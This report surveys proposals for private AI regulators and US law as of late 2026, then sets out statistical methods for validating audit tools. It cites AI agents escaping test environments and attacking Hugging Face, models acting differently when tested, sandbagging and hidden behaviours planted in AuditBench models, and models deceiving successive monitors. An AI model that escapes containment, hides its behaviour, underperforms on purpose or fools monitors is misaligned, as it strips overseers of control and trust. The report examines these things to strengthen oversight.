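# The tools a private AI regulator can use, and how to test whether they work

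## What a private AI regulator is and what it can require

A private AI regulator is a company or non-profit organisation that sets requirements for businesses that build or use artificial intelligence, checks whether they comply, and imposes consequences when they do not. In the fullest version of the idea, it works under a government licence. Private bodies already do parts of this job in other industries. Standards organisations write technical rules, auditors check whether companies follow them, and certification firms grant or refuse a mark of approval. A private regulator would do all of this and could also compel businesses to comply. No American law has yet created one for AI, so anyone designing its tools has to draw on proposals, the practice of today's AI auditors, and the record of other industries.

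In this report, the regulated company is the AI developer or deployer that a private regulator oversees. The licensing authority is the government body that approves private regulators, checks them and can remove them. An outcome is the public result that government asks for, such as a maximum accident rate, not the method of reaching it.

### The regulatory markets model

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) sets out the regulatory model in detail. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University who works on law and AI. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which develops frontier models (the most capable of their day), so he has an interest in how they are regulated. An earlier version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), first circulated as a preprint in December 2019.

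In a regulatory market, the government sets the outcomes that regulation must achieve. These can be numbers, such as a ceiling on accidents involving self-driving cars, or principles, such as a ban on hiring systems that put protected groups at an unjustifiable disadvantage. The licensing authority then licenses several private regulators, each of which must show that its methods achieve those outcomes. Every company in the field must buy regulatory services from one of these regulators, but it can choose which one and can switch.

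Companies would choose a regulator on cost and efficiency. Hadfield and Clark do not want regulators to compete on how well they protect the public, because the licence is supposed to require the same level of protection from all of them. A regulator whose clients miss the required outcomes risks suspension, new conditions or the loss of its licence. Competition should push regulators towards cheaper ways of achieving those outcomes, but this works only if the licensing authority can measure them. Road accidents are frequent enough to count. If the outcome is the absence of a rare catastrophe, an authority could go for years without data that distinguish a careful regulator from a lax one, and the lax one would be cheaper in the meantime.

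Hadfield and Clark's longest example is the risk that someone uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon. Government would announce when it expected to license red-teaming companies (firms that attack a system to find its faults) and a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with one. An expert group inside the licensing authority would judge applicants on a general principle, that their testing justifies high confidence that skilled attackers cannot use the model to help non-state actors produce listed toxins. The group would decide what "high confidence" means, guide early applicants, decide the first applications and re-examine licensees often, adding specific metrics as it learned. Much of the standard would therefore come from the licensing decisions. This is realistic about the state of the science, but it gives the first licensees and the public few set criteria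 for judging the experts' decisions.

### The two deficits

Hadfield and Clark propose the model to address two failings in existing AI governance. The first, which they call a technical deficit, is that laws and guidelines do not specify what a system must do. Under Canadian toy rules, by contrast, a plush toy fails if its fabric, tilted at 45 degrees, catches fire within a second of touching a flame and the fire then spreads 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. No comparable test exists for whether an AI system is "fair", a word with several statistical definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. The international management standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, requires a company to adopt objectives and assess impacts, but lets the company decide what the objectives mean in practice.

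The usual remedy is to let industry standards bodies fill in the detail, which creates what Hadfield and Clark call a democratic deficit. Engineers at the companies that will use the standards write most of them, and the public often has to pay to read them (Hadfield and Clark spent about $2,500 on fourteen AI standards). This arrangement did little harm for screw threads or steam boilers, because companies and the public both wanted boilers to be safe. But how much discrimination a hiring system may produce is a political question, and in the rest of the economy courts and specialised public regulators decide such questions.

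In a regulatory market, elected government makes the value choices when it sets outcomes, and private regulators develop the technical methods for achieving them. This line is harder to draw in practice, because a regulator that picks one statistical measure of fairness over another is also making a value choice. Hadfield and Clark answer that government approves or refuses the regulator's method, which again assumes an authority able to recognise the value choice in a technical decision.

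Hadfield and Clark's own survey contains a counterexample to the claim that governments cannot write technical detail. A Chinese standards body working under state authority turned the country's 2023 rules on generative AI into numerical tests, which require a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. Hadfield and Clark accept that the guidance is clear and note that nobody yet knows how it affects the quality or cost of the systems. The case for private regulators therefore depends less on whether a state can write numerical tests than on whether it can write good ones and keep revising them. Hadfield and Clark's argument here is about incentives, but they mostly assert rather than demonstrate that investors will pay for better methods of regulation if there is a market for them, and that public employees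 have no similar reward.

Another claimed advantage is that government would oversee perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. This advantage mostly disappears for frontier AI, which few companies develop. Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three developers could not sustain a competitive market of regulators. Private regulation is better suited to sectors such as banking or recruitment, where thousands of businesses deploy AI, than to the handful of companies that train the largest models.

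### The list of tools

Hadfield and Clark list the techniques that a private regulator might develop: hardware, risk assessment tools, information processing systems, procedures for managing conflicts or complaints, red-teaming (adversarial testing) protocols, and benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Clark and Hadfield's first version listed all of these except red-teaming protocols and benchmarks. Between the two versions, developers began to test their language models with both methods, and policymakers wrote adversarial testing into an American executive order and a European statute.

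The list is open-ended, and neither version ranks the tools or reports a trial of any of them. Hadfield and Clark do give imagined examples of their use. A regulator of self-driving cars could collect data from the vehicles, use machine learning to spot behaviour that raises the risk of a crash, and then require a risk assessment or even alter the software. A bank's regulator could require differential privacy, a mathematical technique that limits what anyone can learn about one customer from the results of an analysis. For drones with facial recognition, the regulator could require security features, audit accuracy across demographic groups and open a channel for people to report misuse.

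These examples require very different degrees of power. Anyone can open a channel for reports, but a regulator needs legal authority and deep technical access to rewrite the software in somebody else's car. It probably also needs to settle who pays if the change causes an accident.

### Who can compel what

The debate involves five kinds of private body, whose names are often used loosely. A full private regulator, as Hadfield and Clark define it, gets its authority from the contract that the company must sign and from government permission to collect fines or impose requirements. In the first version, they also mentioned powers to order audits and supervision and to revoke a company's licence to operate.

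An auditor examines a company against a standard and reports its findings. It can recommend a repair, but the company decides whether to make it. A certification body has more leverage, because it can withhold or withdraw a certificate that the company wants. An insurer can ask for information before it offers cover, write safety conditions into the policy and charge more for bad practice. But it aims to limit its own losses, which may differ from the public's. An independent verification organisation, or IVO, is an auditor that California has designated as expert in assessing AI risk, and it has an auditor's powers rather than a regulator's.

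| Body | Can it demand access? | Can it order changes? | Can it fine? | Its main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full private regulator | Yes, under a compulsory contract and its licence | Yes | Yes, with government authority | Penalties, perhaps loss of permission to operate |
| Auditor | Only what the client or a statute allows | No | No | An unfavourable report |
| Certification body | As a condition of the certificate | As a condition of the certificate | Not by virtue of certifying | Refusing or withdrawing the certificate |
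| Insurer | As a condition of cover | As a condition of cover | No, but it can raise the premium | Refusing cover |
| IVO under California's SB 813 | Only by agreement | No | No | A report from an expert with state recognition |

One organisation can hold several of these positions at once, and a statute can give any of them more power. For instance, if a law forbade releasing a model without a certificate, the certification body would have close to a regulator's power even if it never issued a fine.

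### Ball's exchange of certification for legal protection

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposed a way to bring companies under private oversight without forcing them. Ball wrote it as a fellow at Fathom, an organisation that promotes this kind of governance, and at the Mercatus Center. He names Hadfield and Clark's work as one of his largest influences, but he replaces their requirement that companies buy regulatory services with a voluntary bargain.

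Under Ball's proposal, a government commission would license private bodies that publish safety and security standards. A developer could opt in, meet the standards of one such body and submit to an audit every year. In return it would get a safe harbour from tort liability, meaning that people harmed when a customer misused the model could not sue the developer for damages. The protection would lapse if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the private body could withdraw it for non-compliance. The commission could also revoke the private body's licence, and every developer certified by that body would then lose its protection at the same time. Ball intends this to stop developers from crowding into the most lenient body, since each developer's protection would depend on the conduct of the others. He admits that the penalty is blunt. A commission may well hesitate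 to use it against a body with many blameless clients.

Ball defends the safe harbour by arguing that AI is a platform technology, like telephones or electricity. Nobody can sue a telephone company for a fraudster's calls. Liability also depends on whether a harm was foreseeable, and it is hard to name a misuse of general intelligence that isn't. But the comparison can also support mandatory regulation, because, as Ball notes, many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in the country, and they had no choice about it.

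The safe harbour does not protect a developer when its own use of a model causes harm. Ball's example is a model that escapes a secure environment and injures outsiders. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes similar incidents from that year, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments and attacked other organisations' systems. Ball's certificate would therefore give little legal protection to a company worried mainly about lawsuits over such incidents.

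Ball allows for weaker versions of the bargain. The safe harbour could apply only below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage, or be replaced by a rebuttable presumption, under which a court assumes that the developer took reasonable care until the injured party proves otherwise. He expects that some companies would decline to join on those terms. How strictly such a private body can regulate therefore depends on how much its clients fear being sued.

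### American law in December 2026

The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the California bill was initially close to Ball's proposal but moved far from it. Fathom sponsored the bill, according to an analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In early drafts, the state's Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and to withdraw certification. A certified developer would have had an affirmative defence against claims for injury or damage, which a later draft reduced to a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. The legislature then removed both the presumption and the certification power.

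On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed what remained of the bill. The statute gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements and criteria for IVOs and the procedures for suspending them. An applicant must disclose the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methodologies it proposes to use. Once designated, it must report every year on its methods and on changes to its funding. No company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or deploy AI in the state. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit carried out to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so the court decides how much weight to give it.

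Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California without registering with the same agency, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. A covered audit is one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, meet independence rules and include remediation measures in each report. Only the auditor has to register, and neither law requires a developer to commission an audit.

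Nine days later, Newsom shortened the timetable with *Executive Order N-9-26*. The agency must now publish the IVO criteria by 1 May 2027 and finish its preparatory work on the auditor registry by 1 December 2027. Newsom also asked for advice by 16 November 2026 on stronger measures, including placing IVOs inside large frontier developers' laboratories and having the IVOs verify the safety frameworks those developers already publish under SB 53, a 2025 California law.

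The resulting report appeared on 18 November 2026, and Hadfield was one of its four expert advisers. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises its recommendations, which include baseline standards set by the state, compulsory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and state authority to order an emergency shutdown. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) adds that the state would license IVOs, could revoke those licences, and should consider assigning auditors to companies itself. The recommendations are not binding unless legislators, who return on 7 December, turn them into law.

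Even a statute that adopted every recommendation would differ from the regulatory market in Hadfield's own paper. Companies would have to accept oversight from a licensed private body, as in the model, but the state would write the baseline standards and hold the shutdown power, leaving the IVO to test and verify. If officials also assigned the auditors, companies could no longer choose their auditor or change to another, and the model's competition depends on that freedom. This may be a good trade, since an auditor has less reason to please a client that cannot dismiss it.

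Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. Mandatory audits are one element of a regulatory market, but the law does not give auditors the power to set requirements or impose penalties. At federal level there is only the White House accord of 29 September 2026, signed by President Trump and six technology companies. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. No American law in force in December 2026 combines government-set outcomes, competing licensed regulators and a duty to buy from one of them.

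### Contract, licence and market pressure

A private body can get a company to do something because the company has agreed to it, because the state has delegated some of its authority to the body, or because refusing would lose the company business or damage its reputation. The tools a body can use depend largely on which of these it can rely on.

A contract can grant almost anything, including inspections, data feeds and financial penalties, if the company signs it. Clark and Hadfield cite an example from the clothing industry of private regulation that depends on contract. After a factory fire in 2012 and the collapse of the Rana Plaza building in 2013, both in Bangladesh, European retailers such as H&M set up an accord that let outside arbitrators enforce safety commitments. The factories had reason to accept such terms because the retailers bought their goods. An AI auditor, by contrast,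 usually sells its services to the company it examines. A contract gives the auditor real leverage only if someone the developer needs, such as a large corporate client, an insurer or a government purchaser, insists on the terms.

A licence can give a regulator powers that no company would grant it voluntarily, but it can also rule out some tools. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven regulators of facial recognition: three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the system's outputs, and one puts cases before jury-like panels of citizens. A country that distrusts juries might license all but the last, while a country that doubts that good training data guarantee fair results might exclude the three that audit the data. A regulator therefore cannot use a method the licensing authority rejects, even if the method works technically.

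AI evaluators today rely mostly on market pressure. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. METR used a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. The investigation shows that a body without statutory powers can examine a serious incident at a leading company, but also that such work can depend heavily on the company's goodwill. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the laboratories keep working with them, Jefferson Public Radio reported.

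The tools on Hadfield and Clark's list differ in how much of this power they need. A private body can run a benchmark on any publicly available model through an ordinary account, unless the terms of service forbid it. A red-team test before release requires the developer to hand over an unreleased system, and a serious risk assessment requires internal documents that the developer could withhold. Controls built into chips need the cooperation of whoever makes or operates the hardware. A complaints office can receive reports from anyone, but it can award a remedy only if the company has agreed in advance to honour its decisions or a statute obliges it to. For each tool, the designer has to know what the regulator can do if the company refuses. An IVO in California could decline the work or, if its contract allowed, report the refusal.

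## How to test whether a regulatory tool works

A private regulator can have the legal power to use a tool and still get unreliable results from it. Validating a tool means showing with evidence that it detects or prevents what it is meant to. No licensed private regulator of AI has operated yet, so nobody has validated a tool in that setting. The evidence on AI comes from researchers who test models. Much of the method comes from medicine, where researchers have spent decades working out when doctors should trust a diagnostic test.

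### Four tests

In 1991 the researchers Fryback and Thornbury sorted the evidence about medical scans into six levels. From lowest to highest, these are whether the scanner works as a machine, whether it finds the disease, and whether the result changes the doctor's thinking, the treatment, the patient's health and the welfare of society. *Beyond Accuracy*, an article on tests for infectious diseases, repeats their warning that each level is necessary but not sufficient. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* adapted the levels to AI software that reads scans.

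A regulator can manage with fewer levels than medicine uses, but it also needs to check whether a tool still works when someone tries to fool it. Medicine mostly ignores this because patients rarely try to fool a blood test, but a company may well try if its product launch depends on the result. Four tests cover what a regulator has to know about a tool.

| Test | Evidence it needs | What a pass leaves open |
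|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: the tool gives the right answer on cases with a known answer | Results on faulty and sound cases, from examiners who do not know which are which | Whether anyone else could get those results |
| Consistency: different operators get the same result | Several operators examining the same cases separately | Whether they all make the same mistake |
| Resistance to gaming: the tool still works when the company tries to look good | Trials in which skilled people try to get a faulty system through | Whether anyone acts on the findings |
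| Effect: using the tool improves the outcome | A comparison of similar companies with and without the tool | Whether the benefit will last as AI systems change |

A tool can pass one of these tests and fail the next. The expert who designed an inspection may carry it out well when nobody else can. Inspectors trained from the same manual may agree and still all miss a fault that the company has learned to hide from the manual's checks. Even an inspection that is accurate, consistent and hard to fool achieves nothing if the company releases the faulty system anyway.

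### Deciding what the tool measures

The regulator first has to say what the tool measures. In measurement theory, which developed in psychology and education, a construct is the quality someone wants to measure, such as honesty, and construct validity is the degree to which a score captures it. Safety is a difficult construct. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes the usual safety score as a proxy of a proxy, because researchers first turn an abstract idea of safety into a set of prompts and then reduce the model's answers to a number. Both steps can lose part of the original idea.

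Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, describes evidence that helps show whether a tool works. The tool should cover the whole construct, including the parts that are hard to score. Its results should track some outside criterion, ideally how the system behaves in real use. They should also agree with other measures of the same quality and differ from measures of other qualities. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses similar ideas to grade published studies. A study earns the top grade only if, among other things, it defines its construct precisely, distinguishes strategic deception from flattery, and addresses mundane explanations such as memorised answers. A licensing authority could apply nearly the same criteria to an applicant.

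### Sensitivity, specificity and false alarms

A test's sensitivity is the share of faulty cases it catches, and its specificity is the share of sound cases it clears. Suppose a private regulator oversees 200 AI systems, of which 10 have a serious fault, and screens them with a test that has 90 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity. The test catches 9 of the faulty systems and misses 1. It also wrongly flags 9 or 10 of the 190 sound systems. Only about half of the 18 or 19 flagged systems are therefore faulty.

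That last figure is the positive predictive value, the probability that a flagged system really has the fault. The negative predictive value, the probability that a cleared system is sound, is above 99 per cent here. Both depend on how common the fault is as well as on the test. About 15 per cent of the alarms would be true if only 2 of the 200 systems were faulty, and about 95 per cent if 100 were. *Interactive visualisation for interpreting diagnostic test accuracy study results* notes that medical studies often report sensitivity and specificity when doctors need the predictive values, and that many doctors struggle to work these out from the reported figures. A regulator buying a tool should expect the same problem and ask for an estimate of how common the fault is.

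A regulator that fined a company whenever a first examination flagged its system would punish about as many innocent companies as guilty ones. It could instead send the flagged systems to a second, different examination. If that examination were equally accurate and its errors were unrelated to the first one's, about 8 faulty systems and, on average, less than one sound system would remain flagged. However, the two examinations together would miss about 2 of the 10 faulty systems.

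AI testers tend to report how often an attack succeeds and pay too little attention to specificity. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, explains why this is a mistake. If an attack succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones, its failure against a particular model cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If it succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 85 per cent of safe ones, its failure cuts those odds by only a third. If the two rates are equal, its failure provides no information. Kaur, who works at the research arm of a security company, chose these rates for illustration, but the same calculation applies whatever the real rates are.

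### Seeded faults

Calculating a test's sensitivity requires knowing which systems are faulty. *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials* describes the standard medical design, in which researchers give a consecutive series of patients both the new test and the best existing one, and keep the two sets of results apart until the end. For AI, there is usually no existing test good enough to compare against; for example, nobody can inspect the inside of a large model and confirm that it has no hidden tendency to deceive.

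An independent team can test a tool or an inspector by planting a known defect, called a seeded fault, and checking whether it is found. The team alters copies of a system, mixes them with unaltered copies and keeps a sealed list of the alterations. Inspectors then examine all the copies with the time and access they would have in an ordinary inspection, and the team compares their findings with the list. To test document reviews in the same way, a team could add a false test record to a company's safety file and see whether the reviewer notices it, as long as someone removes it afterwards.

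In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or harbouring a secret political loyalty, and not to admit it. An AI investigator then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses at the end of every attempt. With only ordinary conversation, it found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts. With the best tool, which used a second model to generate many varied passages for the target to continue, it succeeded in 58.0 per cent. Another tool, which altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, reduced success to 22.3 per cent, so a regulator that adopted it because it sounded sensible would have made its inspections worse.

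In AuditBench, some tools surfaced good evidence when the researchers tried them alone but did not help the investigator, which sometimes neglected the tool, failed to separate signal from noise or drew no conclusion from what it saw. A regulator therefore has to validate the tool and its operator together. Success also varied with how the researchers had planted the fault. The best tool succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, but its advantage was much smaller on models that had learned from examples. Because a tool's sensitivity depends on the type of fault, a sound trial plants several types. All 56 models had a planted fault, so AuditBench gives no estimate of specificity.

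An audit's sensitivity also depends on the auditor's access. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an exercise in which human teams searched a model for a planted objective. Several teams found it, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without those data failed. An auditor that validates its method with full access cannot claim the same sensitivity when a client gives it less access, as may happen to a Californian IVO.

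Small trials leave a lot of doubt about how well a tool works. An inspector who finds 18 of 20 seeded faults has a measured sensitivity of 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 68 to 99 per cent.

### Back-checks

A back-check is a second, independent examination of a sample of cases that someone has already examined. It tests an inspector on real faults rather than the artificial ones used in seeding. Hadfield and Clark suggest a similar check, in which government officials could audit random samples of transactions from the banks under one private regulator to see how much money laundering gets past it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest that an oversight body could have a second auditor repeat an audit with equivalent access.

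In a back-check, the second examiner should not see the first one's conclusions, because people tend to confirm what they have just read. The first examiner should not know which cases will be re-examined. The sample should include systems that the first examiner cleared, because re-examining only flagged systems would reveal false alarms but not the problems the first examiner missed.

A back-check measures how often two examiners disagree. It can show whether the first examination was right only if the second is better. If both examiners miss the same fault, the record will show no disagreement. There are ways to estimate how many faults both have missed, but they assume that the examiners search independently.

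### How many cases to examine

Most inspections of competent companies will find nothing, so a regulator needs to know how much a run of clean results is worth. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5 per cent and solving for p gives an approximate upper bound with 95 per cent confidence:

**upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/n**

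After 300 trials without a failure, the regulator can say with 95 per cent confidence that the system fails less than 1 per cent of the time, but not that it never fails. This bound comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of clean trials. The 3 is −ln(0.05), or 2.996, rounded up. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces bounds of this kind to statistical work from 1934. The constant changes with the confidence required. *SignalCount* (2026), which deals with estimating counts from samples of records, uses 2.303 for 90 per cent.

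The bound will be wrong by chance 5 per cent of the time. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) contains an example in which the true probability was known. An event with a probability of 1 in 70, or 1.43 per cent, did not occur in 256 independent trials. The chance of seeing no occurrences in that many trials was about 2.5 per cent. The rule of three would have put the upper bound at 1.17 per cent, which is below the true probability.

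The second formula comes from the same equation and tells the regulator how large a sample to draw. If a fraction f of all cases is bad, the number it must examine to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one is:

**n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)**

If 5 per cent of cases are bad, n is 58.4, so the regulator must examine 59. If 1 per cent are bad, it must examine 299, and if one in a thousand is bad, 2,995. The formula assumes a very large pool. In the earlier example of 200 systems, 10 of them faulty, examining 51 is enough, because each sound system removed from the pool makes the next draw slightly more likely to be faulty. The formula also assumes that the examiner recognises every bad case. If the examination detects only 90 per cent of bad cases, the regulator should multiply f by 0.9, which raises the 59 to 66.

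Both formulas assume that the trials are independent and that the regulator draws them from the conditions it cares about. Careless test design can break the independence assumption. Three hundred prompts that consist of ten questions, each reworded thirty times, may provide little more evidence than ten trials, and ten trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate as high as about 26 per cent.

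An adaptive AI system can break both assumptions at once. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as quoted in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), concluded that models "distinguish between evaluation and deployment contexts and alter their behaviour accordingly". If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, 300 clean answers may all result from that recognition and provide very little evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Kaur argues formally that when a single strategy governs all the answers, extra prompts cannot reveal more than that strategy allows. Groups of agents that respond to each other's outputs raise a similar difficulty. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), which develops a tighter bound on failures unseen in testing, leaves that case to future work.

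### Agreement between operators

When faults are rare, raw agreement overstates how reliable inspectors are. Two inspectors who each flag 5 per cent of systems at random will still agree on 90.5 per cent, because both clear nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by one minus the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If two inspectors who each flag 5 per cent of systems agree on 95 per cent, kappa is (0.95 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or only about 0.47.

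Caban surveyed 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected statistic. He chose the papers by judgement, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field. He also proposes minimum values for Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic that can handle more than two raters and missing ratings. He suggests 0.70 for scoring safety, and 0.80 where a score decides whether a company may deploy a system or has complied with a rule. These are one researcher's proposals, but a licensing authority needs some minimum and could start with these.

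Agreement between human experts can fall far below the usual minimum. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists use a shared scoring guide to rate 360 AI responses to messages about mental health. Agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 on a scale where 0.40 is usually the minimum, and it was worst for responses about suicide and self-harm. Interviews showed that the psychiatrists disagreed because one put immediate safety first, another cared more about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave weight to culture. More training would not remove such differences, and an average of the three scores would not represent the judgement of any of them. In a regulatory market, the government that sets the outcome is responsible for choosing between those priorities.

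AI graders are more consistent, but they can still disagree with one another. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), three of them marked about 23, 16 and 11 per cent of the same responses as unsafe. Each was consistent when it graded the same response again, so anyone who used only one grader would have seen a stable figure and no sign of the disagreement. Asking a simpler question can improve agreement. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), agreement among three AI reviewers was about 0.8 when they only had to flag or clear a piece of work and about 0.6 when they had to choose among four labels. However, a yes-or-no answer hides the doubtful cases.

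*ReproBridge* (2026), a study of research code and not of safety, had two AI auditors inspect the same 838 results. One rejected 51 and the other 4. If two licensed private regulators disagreed this much, companies would have an obvious reason to prefer the more lenient one, which would distort competition between them. When people checked a sample of the auditors' work, they found that the stricter auditor had caught more invalid results for the same number of false alarms. That check was necessary because agreement alone cannot show who is right. Caban points out that raters who all see the same distorted material can agree perfectly and still be wrong.

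### When the company tries to look good

The UK AI Security Institute's study *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) had one team prepare five models, some of which concealed their abilities during tests, and another team try to identify those. In a practice round, where the first team made only a token effort to deceive, simple methods mostly worked. In the real contest, the investigators classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two that concealed their abilities and accused all three that didn't, which the first team had given odd but harmless habits. When the rules later let the investigators train the models, they classified two of the five correctly. The researchers say the exercise had too few models to calculate detection rates. But the drop in accuracy between the two rounds shows why a regulator should measure accuracy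 separately with and without an opponent.

To run this test, a regulator can pay a skilled team to get a faulty system past its inspectors, and reward the team only if it succeeds. The team should know what a real client would know after several years of inspections, including the published standard and the questions inspectors usually ask.

A regulator can guard against the most common form of gaming, in which a company trains its system on the test, by publishing some questions and keeping others of matched difficulty secret. A system that does much better on the published questions has probably learned those specific questions. Brundage and colleagues add that companies should promise not to view, keep or train on the secret material without the auditor's consent, and that auditors should plant canaries in it, which are distinctive pieces of data that can later reveal whether a model has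 seen the material. If the model runs on the company's own computers, every use of a secret question exposes it to the company, so the regulator needs a steady supply of new ones.

A regulator may also be tempted to look good, and it can try several measures and report only the one that makes its method appear to work. Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, in which an auditor writes down its questions, measures and pass criteria before it sees any results. They also want auditors to confirm that the system tested is the one the company deploys.

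### Whether the outcome improves

*Systematic reviews and meta-analyses addressing comparative test accuracy questions* states that the accuracy of a medical test gives no information about whether using it helps patients. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* gives some reasons an accurate test may not help: a hospital may not be able to deliver it quickly or well enough, the result may not change what the doctor does, or no effective treatment may exist. Regulatory tools can fail in similar ways. An audit can be finished after the product launches, a company can ignore the findings, and some faults in AI models have no reliable repair.

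Randomisation gives the clearest evidence of whether a tool works. A regulator with many clients can choose at random which get a new inspection method and which keep the old one, then compare the results. Random choice makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody has thought to measure. Economists used this method to test pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat.

The main obstacle is sample size. If 10 per cent of companies have a serious incident each year and the tool would halve this, a regulator with 100 companies in each group would expect ten incidents without the tool and five with it, a difference that luck could easily produce. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual level of statistical significance, it would need about 430 companies in each group. A trial of that size is conceivable among businesses that use AI in recruitment,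 but there are too few frontier developers for one. For them, a regulator could still randomise something smaller than a company, such as which software updates get the extra inspection.

If the regulator plans to apply the tool to every company eventually, it can randomly assign the starting dates instead. It can then compare companies that have started with those still waiting. Staggering the dates also helps separate the tool's effect from changes that affect all companies, such as a new generation of models arriving partway through the test.

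A poor outcome measure can ruin either design. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against narrow measures that are easy to score but miss the quality of interest. Counts of recorded incidents are especially likely to mislead, because a good inspection method may lead companies to notice and report more incidents. The regulator should count harm using a source that the tool does not affect, such as hospital records or a blind back-check.

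### Rare catastrophes

None of these designs works for a catastrophe. Under the rule of three, an authority would need 3,000 developer-years without a catastrophe to establish with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one per thousand developer-years. Five frontier developers would take 600 years to accumulate that many. Ten years without a catastrophe at those five companies would provide only 50 developer-years, which is consistent with a rate as high as about 6 per cent a year for each company, or one catastrophe every three or four years among them. Even this assumes that the systems and their safeguards stay the same throughout. If the tool does not work, the authority would find out from the disaster that the regulator was supposed to prevent.

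More laboratory testing helps only up to a point. Kaur considers using 100,000 independent prompts to choose between two hypotheses, one with half the harm rate of the other. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a test that finds no harm cannot halve the odds on the more dangerous hypothesis. The bounds also ignore how much damage a failure would do, a limitation that *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* acknowledges in its own method.

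A regulator can use proxies for disasters, mainly near misses, which are events that moved towards a disaster but stopped short of one. Near misses are more frequent than disasters, and a single one can be very informative. For example, the Hugging Face attack established that AI agents can leave a testing environment and damage an outside organisation, and no number of clean tests could have outweighed that evidence. A regulator can also learn from a near miss which safeguard failed and which one held.

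Near-miss counts cannot give the rate of catastrophes unless somebody knows what share of near misses become catastrophes, and nobody knows that for a disaster that has never happened. Medicine accepts a substitute measure, such as blood pressure in place of heart attacks, only when it predicts the real outcome in the patients concerned, and checking that requires data on real outcomes. A rise in reported near misses may mean either that systems have become more dangerous or that companies have become more honest. If a regulator rewarded low counts, companies would soon report fewer near misses, whether or not their systems had become safer.

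Another approach is to break the catastrophe into steps and test each one. If a model escapes its environment in one attempt in 100, monitoring misses one escape in 100, and the emergency shutdown fails once in 100, multiplying these rates gives a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per attempt. But the multiplication assumes that the safeguards fail for unrelated reasons, and a model that can deceive one monitor may well deceive the next. If one cause defeats all three safeguards, the chance could be as high as one in 100. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* reports a mathematical result that supports this concern. If a system fails only when all its parts fail, and those failures may depend on each other in any way, testing the parts separately gains nothing over testing the whole system.

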